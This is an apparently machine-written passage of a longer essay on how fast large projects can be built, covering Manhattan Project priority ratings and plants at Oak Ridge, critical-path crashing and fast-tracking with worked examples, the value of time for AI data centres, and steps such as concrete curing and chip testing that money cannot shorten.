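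Y-12 made its first deliveries about a year after groundbreaking, but they were far too small for a bomb. The Hiroshima bomb, dropped on 6 August 1945, used uranium-235 from Y-12's final stage. Y-12 therefore took at most 30 months from groundbreaking to produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb, or at most 35 months from September 1942, when the project's leaders agreed to build the plant.

### How the priority rating worked

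American factories had more war orders than they could fill at once. The War Production Board, which controlled wartime industry, gave each programme a priority rating. Buyers put the rating on their purchase orders, and manufacturers had to accept those orders and schedule them by rank. The Manhattan Project started at AA-3. The higher ratings were, in ascending order, AA-2X, AA-1 and AAA.

AA-3 was the usual rating for war construction in 1942. According to the Manhattan District, the rating helped hide how unusual the project was. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also barred construction projects from using AA-1 and AA-2, which they reserved for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and aviation fuel.

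General Leslie Groves took command of the project in September 1942 and obtained a higher rating within two days, according to the Department of Energy. The new rating was AAA, which he could give only to individual items that would otherwise arrive too late. The head of the War Production Board agreed to this on 19 September, and the Army formally authorized it a week later. Everything else stayed at AA-3 until March 1943, when it rose to AA-2X, and did not reach AA-1 until July 1944.

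In early 1943 the project needed about $5 million of equipment from five General Electric plants, where more than 80% of existing orders already had an AA-1 rating. Groves wrote that the company could not schedule a delivery for an order rated AA-3. An AAA rating put the equipment ahead of all other orders, which was more than he needed, so he asked for permission to use AA-1 as well and received it that February.

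The War Production Board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating. Because this would have revealed secrets, one liaison officer in Washington issued the project's ratings himself and reported each one within 24 hours, an arrangement no other programme had.

By March 1946 the project had issued AAA ratings, the highest priority, for more than $77 million of goods. Some of these goods went to other sites, but even the full amount would be only about a tenth of what Y-12 and K-25 cost to build. Most purchases evidently didn't need the top rating. But a few missing valves can keep a plant from running, so a small share of the spending may account for much of the time saved.

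When a rating wasn't enough, the War Production Board could order a specific manufacturer to make something ahead of all other work. The project benefited from these directives more than any other wartime programme, receiving about 1,200 of the highest-level directives for steel alone. It also had priority for workers. By May 1945, only certain aircraft carriers shared its top place on the list that guided how labour was allocated, and the project took precedence if the two conflicted.

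The project's first claim on supplies also caused problems. At Thordarson Electric in Chicago, different parts of the project had placed more than 100 AAA orders for transformers and other components, and each contractor insisted that its own job mattered most. Because these orders all had the same rating, project officials ended up scheduling nearly the whole plant's output for about a year. Contractors also placed a great many last-minute orders, partly because they knew they would get whatever they asked for.

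### What other users gave up

Between October 1944 and February 1945, the Manhattan Project accounted for $9 million of the $22 million in AAA orders, or 41%. The rest of the Army had 23%, and all other users had 36%.

The project took up nearly all the capacity of some suppliers. In summer 1944 it reserved about 95% of the alloy-steel machining capacity at Duriron, an Ohio valve maker, where its orders conflicted with those for the production of aviation fuel, chemicals for heavy ammunition, and tyre cord. Its orders for bellows, a flexible metal part, occupied the entire bellows industry. When production of K-25's pumps fell behind at Allis-Chalmers, a machinery company, the government ordered about 300 machinists to move from the company's main plant to the pump work.

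It is hard to tell how much this hurt the rest of the war effort. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote in January 1944 that the project's needs had not been large enough to interfere seriously with other important programmes. But he was asking the War Production Board to reaffirm the project's first claim, so he had a reason to play down the harm. According to the Manhattan District's own history, the last-minute orders tended to upset production and delay other important programmes, and the War Production Board and the Army's supply command constantly complained. The history is better evidence than Patterson's letter because it was meant to show how careful the project had been.

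The project tried to limit the disruption to other users. Nearly all its construction equipment came from other government projects, and it acquired about 4,000 used machine tools along with 5,000 new ones. In early 1944 Los Alamos wanted 70 tools that would take manufacturers four to six months to deliver. Officers learned that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at the Brewster plant on Long Island, stationed a man there to stop anyone else removing the tools, and got all 70. Other claimants lost their chance at these tools, but no factory had to interrupt an order to make them. Some of the project's speed therefore came from searching harder for equipment than others did, which a private builder could also do.

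### The silver loan

Y-12's magnets needed thousands of tons of metal to carry their electric current. Copper was the obvious choice, but the Army needed it for shells. Silver conducts electricity slightly better, and the Treasury had a lot of it in storage. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked to borrow some, according to Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010).

The first estimate was about 6,000 tons of silver, but the Treasury's loan grew to about 14,700 tons as the government enlarged the plant. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* describes how contractors melted the bars and cast them into magnet coils and heavy conductors between October 1942 and September 1944. After the war, workers dismantled the magnets and returned nearly all the silver to the Treasury.

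The loan deprived other users of very little, because the silver had been sitting in vaults and using it left copper for the shells. Casting it still took furnaces and labour. But the loan depended on a stockpile that the government had built up for other reasons, much as xAI's Colossus depended on an empty factory. Few builders will have a substitute for their scarcest material already in storage.

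### Finished buildings and working plants

Priority could get parts to Oak Ridge quickly, but it couldn't ensure that they worked. In January 1943, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*, Groves set a deadline of 1 July for the first of Y-12's "racetracks", the large ovals of magnets and vacuum tanks that separated the uranium. Crews broke ground on 18 February and were soon building faster than engineers could supply blueprints, but they still missed the deadline.

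When operators tried to run the first racetrack that autumn, its tanks leaked and the magnets pulled them out of line. Welds failed, circuits malfunctioned, and the operators made frequent mistakes. The worst problem was that the magnet coils short-circuited because of rust and sediment in their cooling oil. Groves inspected the coils on 15 December and sent them back to the manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers. The plant already had a building, equipment, and almost 5,000 trained operating and maintenance workers, but no working racetrack.

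Atomic Archive blames the failures on the decision to build without a pilot plant. A pilot plant would probably have exposed the dirty oil, but it might have taken a year to build and test. The second racetrack was producing early in 1944, so skipping the pilot probably still saved time. However, the repairs meant that Allis-Chalmers had to work on the same coils twice, and the company was also making K-25's pumps.

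K-25 had a more basic problem, because no one had made a suitable barrier when President Roosevelt approved the plant on 28 December 1942. The barrier needed an enormous number of tiny, uniform holes and had to withstand a very corrosive gas. By March 1943 the designers had a general layout but couldn't finish the design until they knew what the barrier and seals would be.

The builders began with the power plant because its generators would take a long time to arrive. It was also the safest part to build first, since the government could sell it to the Tennessee Valley Authority if the separation process failed. Crews broke ground for the process buildings in September and started pouring concrete in late October. The project's leaders chose a barrier in January 1944, but the barrier problem did not seem close to fully solved until late that year.

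The first few stages were ready for testing in April 1944, seven months after groundbreaking, but they couldn't enrich uranium without acceptable barriers. Production began ten months later, in February 1945. Building during the search for a barrier still saved time, because the structure was mostly built when the barriers arrived. It was a gamble, since the search might have failed or the barrier might not have fit the building.

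### The cost of building several routes

Nobody knew in 1942 which process would work. The report Roosevelt approved in June described four possible ways to make material for a bomb. It recommended giving the highest priority to the most promising plants that would take least from other urgent programmes. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a review committee judged in December that gaseous diffusion, the process used at K-25, had the best overall chance of success, and it also backed full-size plutonium reactors. The government pursued both and also went ahead with Y-12.

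If each of n routes has the same chance p of succeeding by a deadline, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each route has an independent 50% chance of working, building three instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 50% to 87.5%, and roughly triples the cost. At Oak Ridge the chances were not fully independent, because the plants relied on some of the same manufacturers. A serious failure at Allis-Chalmers could have delayed both Y-12 and K-25.

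In the final months of the war, S-50 enriched the uranium slightly, K-25 enriched it further, and Y-12 completed the enrichment. After the war, K-25's process, gaseous diffusion, proved the most efficient, and by the end of 1946 workers had dismantled 15 of Y-12's 17 racetracks. Planners who had foreseen this in 1942 might have skipped Y-12 and saved more than half a billion dollars, but K-25 started too late to have produced the uranium for a bomb by August 1945 on its own.

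Building a second large plant cost $300 million to $500 million. Probably neither plant could have met the deadline alone, so much of that money paid for extra output as well as for insurance against failure. Even if only half of it counts as insurance, the insurance still cost hundreds of millions. A comparison of Oak Ridge with a project that builds a single plant should include the cost of all the routes, because the builders could not have known which ones to leave out.

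### S-50 and K-25's steam

By June 1944 both Y-12 and K-25 were having problems, and Groves approved S-50 as a third source of enriched uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge*. He wanted the plant built in about 90 days. The National Park Service credits its builders with a "record time" of 69 days.

That figure matches the time from the start of construction on 9 July to 16 September, when the first of 21 sections began operating and only about a third of the plant was complete. Leaks then held back production for months. All 21 sections were running by March 1945, about nine months after Groves's approval, which is still very quick but four times as long as the record.

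Two large advantages also helped S-50's builders set their record. They could copy a pilot plant that the Navy had built in Philadelphia, so they had little left to design. Each of the 21 sections reproduced the pilot's arrangement of about a hundred tall columns. The builders could also take steam from K-25's power plant next door, as the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* explains. Crews had started that power plant 13 months before Groves approved S-50, and the steam was available because K-25 still lacked its barriers.

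If S-50 had needed its own steam supply, and building one had taken ten months from approval, the first section couldn't have started before late April 1945, seven months later than it did. K-25 was already producing by then, so there would have been little reason to build S-50. A smaller boiler house might have been quicker to build, but almost certainly not in time for a September start.

S-50 was also a poor plant by ordinary standards. It used too much energy for the uranium it enriched, and the government shut it down in 1946. This was acceptable during the war because even slightly enriched feed helped the other plants, but a commercial owner would want a plant worth running for longer than two years.

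### Testing a record for priority

A researcher can judge how much a record build depended on priority by listing the supplies that were scarce at the time, dividing the amount of each that the project took by the total available during the same months, and finding out who waited for the rest. It is best to define each supply narrowly, because the project's share of all American steel would be a poor measure of its effect on companies that needed Duriron's valves.

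| Supply | Share or amount taken | Who waited |
|---|---|---|
| AAA orders, October 1944 to February 1945 | 41% | Probably lower-rated customers of the same factories |
| Duriron's alloy-steel machining, from summer 1944 | About 95% | Possibly fuel, ammunition and tyre programmes |
| Thordarson's output, for about a year | Nearly all | Its other customers, probably including makers of military radios |
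| Treasury silver | 14,700 tons | Apparently nobody |

If a project took a large share of the available supply, another builder may not get the same deliveries. Other users didn't necessarily suffer, since they may have had stocks or other suppliers. Even if the project's share was small, others may still have gone short if it took the only units available that month.

The test also applies to private projects, though they usually get priority with money instead of a government rating. xAI reportedly rented a quarter of America's mobile cooling capacity for Colossus, which could have left other customers paying more or waiting. Priority also depends on there being resources to claim. Japan's wartime atomic research could not keep a high priority as shortages worsened, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a Department of Energy history.

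An estimate for a builder without priority should use the delivery times that suppliers quote to ordinary customers. If an item is on the critical path, the extra wait for it adds directly to the lead time. For the machine tools that Los Alamos wanted in early 1944, that wait would have added as much as four to six months.

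## Pricing the time saved: crashing and fast-tracking

A private builder has no government rating that gives its orders priority, but it can pay for speed. Project planners use the term "crashing" for spending more to shorten tasks on the critical path. Applying a record to another project requires knowing how much crashing the record builder did, because an owner with less money, or less to gain from opening early, would reasonably spend less on it.

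### The critical path method

The standard way to calculate the cost of saving time comes partly from DuPont, which had built Hanford. In late 1956, its engineers began studying whether computers could help plan large projects, and the computer maker Remington Rand sent James Kelley to work with them. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes the resulting method.

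The planner lists every task and the tasks that must finish before it can start. Working forward from the first day gives the earliest date each task can start, and working backward from the completion date gives the latest date it can end without delaying the project. A task is critical if the time between those two dates is exactly as long as the task itself. Any other task has some slack, so it can run somewhat late without delaying the project.

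Each task also has two durations. The normal duration is the one at which the task costs least, and the crash duration is the shortest possible at any price. Kelley and Walker usually assumed that the cost rises in a straight line between the two. The planner can then price a faster schedule as follows:

1. Set every task to its normal duration and find the critical path.
2. Shorten the cheapest critical task by one month.
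3. Find the critical path again, because another chain of tasks may now be just as long.
4. Repeat until every task on some critical path is at its minimum.

When two critical paths are equally long, shortening only one of them does not finish the project sooner. The planner needs the cheapest set of tasks to shorten that includes at least one from each critical path. Luo, Jin and Ye (2024) explain how to find it in *Simple k-crashing Plan with a Good Approximation Ratio*. They treat each critical task as a pipe whose capacity is its cost per unit of time saved, and look for the cheapest way to cut every route from start to finish. A task that cannot be shortened further has unlimited capacity, so the cut avoids it.

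This step-by-step procedure is practical but does not always find the cheapest schedule. A month bought early on may become unnecessary after later purchases, but the procedure never reverses a purchase. Luo and colleagues prove that saving k months this way costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the true minimum, or 2.45 times for six months.

Exact methods are much older. Kelley, in a 1961 paper also called *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, and Fulkerson, in *A Network Flow Computation for Project Cost Curves* (1961), independently solved the whole problem at once. If task i has normal duration Dᵢ, crash duration dᵢ and a cost of cᵢ for each month saved, the planner chooses durations yᵢ to minimise

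Σ cᵢ(Dᵢ − yᵢ),

where each yᵢ lies between dᵢ and Dᵢ and the project finishes by a chosen date. Solving this for one date after another gives a curve of the lowest cost for each possible length of the project.

### A worked example

Take an invented factory with five tasks:

| Task | Normal months | Minimum months | Cost per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 4 | 3 | $4m |
| Shell | 5 | 3 | $6m |
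| Equipment delivery | 12 | 9 | $15m |
| Installation | 4 | 2 | $10m |
| Commissioning | 3 | 2 | $8m |

The owner orders the equipment on the first day. The shell follows the foundations. Installation needs both the shell and the equipment, and commissioning comes last.

At normal speed, the foundations and shell take nine months and equipment delivery takes twelve. The critical path therefore runs through equipment delivery, installation and commissioning, and takes 19 months. Commissioning costs the least to shorten, so the owner shortens it first, then installation, then equipment delivery.

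| Length of project | Task shortened | Cost of this month | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 months | – | – | 0 |
| 18 months | Commissioning | $8m | $8m |
| 17 months | Installation | $10m | $18m |
| 16 months | Installation | $10m | $28m |
| 15 months | Equipment delivery | $15m | $43m |
| 14 months | Equipment delivery | $15m | $58m |
| 13 months | Equipment delivery | $15m | $73m |

Once the schedule is down to 13 months, the equipment cannot arrive any sooner, so spending more would not finish the factory earlier. Foundations and shell are the two cheapest tasks to shorten, but the owner never shortens them, because crashing them as well would cost another $16 million and the factory would still take 13 months.

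If the supplier could deliver in eight months instead of nine, saving another month would cost $19 million. The foundations and shell would also be on the critical path by then, so the owner would have to pay $4 million for faster foundations as well as $15 million for faster equipment.

Existing assets change the result in a way that is easy to misjudge:

| What the owner already has | Normal length | Shortest length | Cost of the shortest |
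|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 months | 13 months | $73m |
| A finished shell | 19 months | 13 months | $73m |
| The equipment | 16 months | 10 months | $44m |
| Both | 7 months | 4 months | $28m |

Having an empty building alone saves no time, because the owner still has to wait for the equipment. Having the equipment alone cuts the shortest possible build time by three months. Having both cuts it by nine months, three times the sum of the separate savings. Anyone who credits a four-month build to only the building or only the equipment will expect far too much from another project that has just one of them.

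### Why the price of a month rises

In the example the price rises from $8 million to $15 million a month simply because the owner buys the cheapest months first. The price of shortening a single task usually rises too. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (2025) attributes this to diminishing returns and the growing effort of coordination, and models the cost of a task as

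C(T) = C₀ + a(e^(b(N − T)) − 1),

where N is the normal duration, T the chosen one, C₀ the minimum cost, and a and b set how steeply the cost rises. If b is 0.5 per month, each month saved costs about 65% more than the one before. Suppose the first month of faster equipment delivery still cost $15 million. The three months would then cost about $80 million instead of $45 million, and the 13-month factory would need about $108 million of crashing instead of $73 million. The formula is an assumption about the shape of the curve, so a real project would need its own quotes from suppliers.

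The price of saving time with overtime can rise even when the overtime rate is fixed. Suppose a job takes a crew 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, and the employer pays time and a half beyond that. At 60 hours a week, the job takes eight weeks and the wage bill rises by 17%. But if tired workers get 20% less done per hour, the job takes ten weeks and the wage bill rises by 46%, so the employer pays nearly three times as much extra to save half as much time.

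Space and the supply of workers also limit how many people can be added to a job. Kelley and Walker describe a job that could use ten workers but has room for only five. When DuPont's engineers tested the method on a new chemical plant, they added an allowance for congestion to the cost of each crashed task. The company's ordinary schedulers had ignored the available space and planned to bring in workers faster than the site could take them, and they noticed the mistake only once work was under way. In another case, the chosen schedule needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and fitting the work to eight lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

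Some tasks can't be shortened gradually, so the owner has to buy the whole time saving or none of it. In the discussion after the paper, Kelley pointed out that a builder can use ordinary concrete or the quick-setting kind, but nothing in between.

### Fast-tracking and the risk of rework

Crashing assumes that each task finishes before the next one starts. Fast-tracking, which DuPont used at Hanford, lets tasks overlap, so the builder may have to redo some of the work, and the price depends partly on luck.

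Suppose an overlap saves s months if all goes well. With probability p the early work turns out to be wrong, and putting it right takes r months and costs R. On average,

expected months saved = s − p × r,

expected extra cost = p × R.

If the invented factory takes three months to design, and a cautious owner waits for the design before ordering the equipment or starting the foundations, the whole project takes 22 months. Ordering the equipment at once saves three months, provided the foundations can still be ready in time. If there is a 25% chance that the final design needs different equipment, and changing the order would cost $30 million and add four months, the owner saves two months on average at an expected cost of $7.5 million. That is $3.75 million a month, about half the price of the cheapest month saved by crashing.

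The average combines two very different outcomes. Three times out of four, the owner saves three months at no extra cost. The fourth time, the factory opens a month later than under the cautious plan and costs $30 million more. The gamble costs less per month saved than crashing the commissioning if the chance of a wrong order is below about 39%. Above 75%, it loses time on average.

Fast-tracking also saves no time on tasks that have slack. The foundations and shell have three months of it, so the owner could wait until the design was complete before starting them, without delaying the project. Pouring concrete early would risk rework and save no time, unless the owner had also paid for faster equipment and used up the slack.

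The risk of rework grows as a builder overlaps more tasks. With five overlaps, each with an independent 25% chance of rework, the chance of avoiding rework entirely is only 24%. A forecast based on a record-setting fast-tracked project should therefore allow for rework that the record builder may have avoided by luck.

### What speed costs on real projects

DuPont's first test, on a $10 million chemical plant, suggested that building faster could cost little. The team broke the construction work into 393 jobs and calculated that the plant could open two months sooner at no extra cost. Cutting another two months would add just 1% to the variable direct cost. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical, so only those needed extra money. Seven of the 156 design and delivery constraints were critical deliveries, and the ordinary schedulers had missed three of them.

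The method's inventors made these calculations, and DuPont did not use the schedule to run the project. The company's Louisville works gives better evidence because it put the method into practice. The works had to shut down a chemical unit regularly for maintenance, and better planning cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93. Kelley and Walker expected crashing the critical jobs to cut it further, to 78. Planning therefore saved about twice as many hours as they expected crashing to save, though a repeated overhaul is much easier to plan than a new plant.

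A far larger sample also suggests that many projects could go faster without costing more. *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated the relationship between time and cost for 459 oil and gas projects worldwide from 1997 to 2010. On average, finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million. Only about 12% of the projects fit the crashing model, in which finishing sooner costs more.

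The result contradicts the model less than it seems to. The model assumes a well-planned project on which every task already costs as little as possible, and most real projects fall far short of that. Finishing sooner also saves money, because the owner pays for site offices, managers and loans for as long as construction lasts. If these came to $9 million a month at the invented factory, the first month of crashing would pay for itself.

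The $6.3 million figure probably still overstates what an owner could save by deciding to hurry. Bad ground or a failed supplier makes a project both late and expensive, and such delays are hard to separate from the effects of a slow schedule. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that larger firms with more experienced managers tended to compress time more efficiently, as did firms working in richer and more stable countries. A struggling builder cannot get these advantages by setting an earlier deadline. A project already close to the record has presumably used up most of the ways to save time at no extra cost, so cutting another month is likely to be expensive.

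Investors seem to value the ability to build quickly. Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2008), in *Speed and Tobin's Q*, compared oil and gas firms' building times from 1996 to 2005 with their market value relative to their assets. When a firm's own capabilities made it 5%, or about a month, faster than the industry norm, the market value of the whole firm, not of one plant, was $214.3 million higher on average. The published version, *The Right Speed and Its Value* (2015), more explicitly attributes the gain to being good at building fast rather than to beating competitors' times, so a firm that overspends to match a fast rival should not expect the same gain.

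Evidence from outside construction is older and less direct. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) used data on 29 product innovations to study the trade-off between time and cost. They examined how much firms overlapped project stages and compared actual durations with those that would have been most profitable. The comparison depends on managers' own estimates, and developing a product differs from building a plant, so the study is more useful for framing the problem than for estimating what it costs to build a factory faster.

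Edward Merrow, founder of the consultancy Independent Project Analysis, is the best-known critic of rushing very large projects. *Book Review* (2016), a review of his book on industrial megaprojects, lists "I want it NOW!" among the seven big mistakes he describes. *Edward Merrow Reveals Why Megaprojects Fail*, his firm's summary of a magazine interview titled "Speed Kills", reports that 65% of megaprojects fail. In earlier data, Merrow had found that about half of offshore projects above $1 billion succeeded, while most of those between $300 million and $600 million did.

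None of these figures isolates the effect of haste. Merrow's firm blames the scope of megaprojects as well as poor practices, and large projects could fail more often even on relaxed schedules. In the offshore data, success also means keeping the promises the owner made when committing the money. An owner who promises an impossible date therefore fails by this measure, even if the plant opens sooner than a cautious owner's would have. Merrow's work gives good reason to expect trouble from a rushed megaproject, but it does not provide a cost per month saved.

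### What an earlier opening is worth

An owner should keep shortening the schedule as long as the next month saved costs less than it is worth. *Min cost flow on unit capacity networks and convex cost K-flow* (2016) describes this as a second form of the crashing problem, in which the planner sets no deadline and maximises the reward for finishing early minus the cost of speeding up the work. If a month is worth $12 million to the owner of the invented factory, the best schedule is 16 months. At $20 million it is 13 months, and it stays at 13 even at $300 million because the schedule cannot be shortened any further.

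In a talk, Catherine Hunt Ryan, who runs the manufacturing and technology business of the construction company Bechtel, estimated that a 1-gigawatt (GW) AI data centre earns about $29 million a day (Bermudez, 2026, *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center*). She called the estimate conservative. At that rate, a month is worth about $870 million. Building the data centre costs roughly $15 billion, plus $35 billion for the chips.

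At that rate, revenue is about $880 million a month. Electricity for a full gigawatt, at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, would cost about $50 million a month, leaving around $830 million before other running costs. Six months of revenue would be $5.3 billion, but Hunt Ryan put the effect of a six-month schedule change at "more than two billion dollars", or about $330 million a month. The lower figure may allow for costs or a gradual start.

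How much income a delay destroys depends on whether the owner can also postpone the chip order. Owners replace the chips every four to six years, according to Hunt Ryan, so chips stored while waiting for power lose part of a short working life. If the order can be postponed, most of the income arrives later instead of disappearing, and the loss may be closer to the interest on the money already spent. At 10% a year on $15 billion of construction, that interest is $125 million a month. A reasonable range for the value of a month is therefore $125 million to $830 million, or about 1% to 5.5% of the construction cost. Bechtel sells fast construction, which is a reason to be careful with the upper end.

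Such values make extreme measures affordable. Hunt Ryan said a project of this size may need more than 5,000 craft workers at its peak. At an assumed $100 an hour, including overheads, and 50 hours a week, 5,000 workers cost about $108 million a month. Doubling their pay for 18 months would add $1.9 billion. That would be worthwhile if the facility opened two and a half months earlier at the highest value of a month, or six months earlier at the middle value. At the lowest value, it would have to open almost 16 months earlier, which is hardly possible in an 18-month project.

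A record set by a data centre can therefore be a poor guide to how fast an ordinary factory will be built, even if the buildings are similar. The owner of a plant that earns $5 million a month has no reason to rent every available generator or double wages, and will build more slowly by choice. Forecasters should first estimate how much the owner would gain by finishing a month sooner.

Hawk, Pacheco-de-Almeida and Yeung (2012), in *Fast-Mover Advantages*, studied firms entering the liquefied natural gas business around the Atlantic from 1996 to 2007. They found support for the idea that a firm able to build quickly can also wait longer before investing, because rivals are less likely to get there first. The firm then knows more about the market when it decides. Calculations that start on the day of the decision leave out this benefit.

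### The three-hour house

Houses normally take months to build, but a video from the early 1980s shows workers in a competition finishing one in under three hours. The house was an ordinary timber-framed one that met the building code and had no prefabricated sections. Austin Vernon's *How to Build a House in One Day* (2023) uses the case to argue that ordinary building times are mainly a result of economics rather than technique, because building so fast takes a great deal of planning and leaves many workers idle.

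Building a house in three hours requires every trade to be on site at once, with many of the workers waiting around for their few minutes of work. The three-hour record also covers only construction, and most of the lead time came before it, when a team of professionals spent months planning. An ordinary builder avoids paying for idle workers and months of planning by bringing in each trade when it is needed, but then no one works on the house at night, on weekends, or whenever a contractor is busy elsewhere.

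Idle labour can multiply a builder's wage bill. Suppose a house needs 2,400 hours of work, split equally between six trades that work one after another. If each trade comes only for its own part, the wage bill at $50 an hour is $120,000. If all six wait on site throughout, the builder pays for six hours for every hour worked, and the bill rises by $600,000 to $720,000. At $5 an hour, the same waiting would add only $60,000.

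Vernon expects humanoid robots to bring labour costs down to a few dollars an hour. He also expects them to remove most of the waiting, because the same robot could finish the carpentry and start on the plumbing, and could work nearly around the clock. He estimates that a house takes between 1,500 and 5,000 hours of work and that a hundred robots could build most houses in a day. The one-day figure holds for houses that take up to about 2,400 hours, if each robot works as fast as a person and never stops. Elsewhere in the essay he considers robots that are half as capable as people and work 16 hours a day. A hundred of those would still need only two to six days.

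Vernon sees other obstacles besides labour. Materials would have to be on site from the start, with plenty to spare. Inspectors would have to work alongside the robots or watch their video, and a customer who changed the plans could hold everything up. He hopes cities would speed up permits once a wait of several weeks looked absurd beside a one-day build. That prediction depends on politics and is much less certain than the point about idle workers.

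We can use the invented factory to test how far the argument applies to industry. Suppose robots cut the cost of shortening the four on-site tasks to a tenth and leave equipment delivery unchanged. Crashing the schedule by the first three months would then cost $2.8 million instead of $28 million, so almost any owner would build in 16 months instead of 19. This is the flatter curve that Vernon predicts. But the last three months of crashing would still cost $45 million, and the shortest possible time would still be 13 months.

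Robots might also make the site work much quicker. If they halved the minimum duration of all four tasks, the factory would take 11 months to build. If they did the work instantly, it would still take nine months, because the supplier needs that long to deliver. Spending more would do little to shorten that wait, mostly because of limits inside the supplier's factory, where robots might eventually help too.

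If the equipment were already in hand, the same robots would make far more difference. Halving the minimum durations would cut the factory's schedule from ten months to five. Vernon's examples are mostly of this kind, since timber and plasterboard are easy to stockpile. For megaprojects, he suggests going back to simple materials such as gravel, cement, reinforcing bars and pipes, with few specialised components, so that robots could do most of the work on site. That could suit roads, and perhaps much of the structure of a nuclear plant. It would help less with a data centre, where the chips alone cost more than twice as much as the construction.

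## Finding the steps that money and labour do not shorten

In the crashing example, extra spending could not shorten the hypothetical factory's schedule below 13 months because the supplier could not deliver the equipment any sooner. Real projects have similar limits. To find them, a forecaster can assume that the owner has already paid for extra shifts, spare materials and fast delivery. The forecaster can then list the tasks still on the critical path and ask why each takes as long as it does.

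A step that money and labour do not shorten may be slow because of a law of nature, a safety margin or a habit. Nobody can change a law of nature, but a builder can often switch to a method that avoids the slow step. A safety margin can shrink if someone measures more carefully or accepts more risk, and people can drop a habit as soon as they have a reason to. Many steps are slow for more than one of these reasons.

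| Step | Typical time | Why it takes that long | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaching its specified strength | 28 days | Chemistry, but the 28 days are a convention | Warm curing, precast parts, steel |
| Soft clay settling under a building | Years | Law of nature | Drains, piles |
| Heating a large glass furnace | 1–2 weeks | Law of nature plus a margin | Few |
| Assembling a machine that prints advanced chips | 4–5 months | Mostly working methods and testing | Shorter tests |
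| Reliability test for a new chip | 6 weeks | Safety margin | More heat, more samples |
| One pass of wafers through an advanced chip factory | About 3 months | Processing, plus queues between machines | Priority for test wafers |

### Concrete, clay and heat

Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water. Engineers usually specify the strength it must have after 28 days, but builders continue as soon as it can bear the next load, often within a few days. The reaction runs about seven times as fast at 60°C as at 20°C, so a day of steam curing at 60°C hardens concrete about as much as a week at 20°C. But concrete cured hot ends up a little weaker, and if cured above about 70°C it may crack years later. Builders can also have the parts cast elsewhere while crews prepare the ground, or use a steel frame, which needs no curing. Prefabrication still takes time in the factory, as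 it did for Broad Group's 57-storey tower, so it helps most when something else is delaying work on the site.

Soft clay can take far longer. A new building squeezes water out of the clay, and the ground keeps sinking until the water has escaped. The time for 90% of the settlement is roughly

t = 0.85 × H² / c,

where H is the furthest the water has to travel and c measures how easily the clay drains. For a layer ten metres thick that drains at the top and bottom, H is five metres. If c is 2 square metres a year, the wait is more than ten years. But because the distance is squared, shortening it helps enormously. Vertical drains a metre and a half apart would cut the wait to less than a year, and piles driven down to firm ground avoid most of it. The piledrivers on Tesla's muddy Shanghai site were probably there for this reason.

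Heating large equipment follows a similar rule, since heat also takes four times as long to travel twice as far. If the brick lining of a furnace warms too quickly, the hot face expands before the rest and the bricks crack. Operators heat the lining more slowly than they strictly need to, because replacing a cracked one would take far longer than a few days of careful heating.

### Tests that have to run for a set time

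A test has to last longer than the slowest fault takes to appear. B Reactor's xenon problem showed up only after hours of running, so a one-hour trial would have missed it. For products that must last for years, engineers speed up the faults. A common test for new chips runs a few hundred of them at 125°C for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. That represents around nine years of use at 55°C, under the usual assumptions about how heat speeds up failure.

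Whether more money could shorten the six weeks depends on the kind of fault. If failures happen at random, testing ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time gives the same information. That doesn't work for failures caused by wear, because none of the chips would have aged enough.

Some testing takes longer than necessary. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said it saw "opportunities to reduce the testing protocol and still maintain quality", according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Whether quality holds will become clear when customers use the machines. ASML evidently began looking for these time savings in earnest only when customers wanted more machines than it could make.

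### Separating a queue from a process

A supplier's quoted delivery time usually combines two things: the time it takes to make the item, and the time spent waiting for earlier customers' orders. The way to separate them is to ask how long the item would take to make if nobody were ahead in line. If N orders are ahead, the supplier finishes r a year, and each takes p years to make, the wait is about

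W = N/r + p.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought a brand-new customer would probably wait a couple of years for one of ASML's machines (quoted in Jacobs, 2026, *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*). Assembling a machine takes perhaps four or five months once the parts are in stock, so the customer would spend about 19 months of that wait in the queue. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 this year, which implies that roughly 100 machines would be ahead of the new customer's.

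The company plans to increase output by 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring output to about 85 machines a year and then 110. For a buyer with the same 100 machines ahead in the queue, the wait would fall from two years to about 19 months at 85 a year and 16 months at 110. No expansion of this kind would bring the wait below the four or five months that assembly takes.

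ASML's output has already grown quickly. In an investor call transcribed in *ASML Holding NV*, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said he expected 2026 shipments to be more than 50% above the previous year's. But the queue may not get shorter, because orders have grown too. According to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, Fouquet said in July that customers had booked nearly all of the enlarged capacity through 2027.

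Suppliers seldom publish the process time, but delivery times from a slack year come close to it, as does the wait of a customer with absolute priority, such as the Manhattan Project with its AAA orders. The time also depends on which parts are in stock. If ASML's suppliers still had to make the mirrors, an EUV machine would take much longer than five months, even with nobody ahead in the queue.

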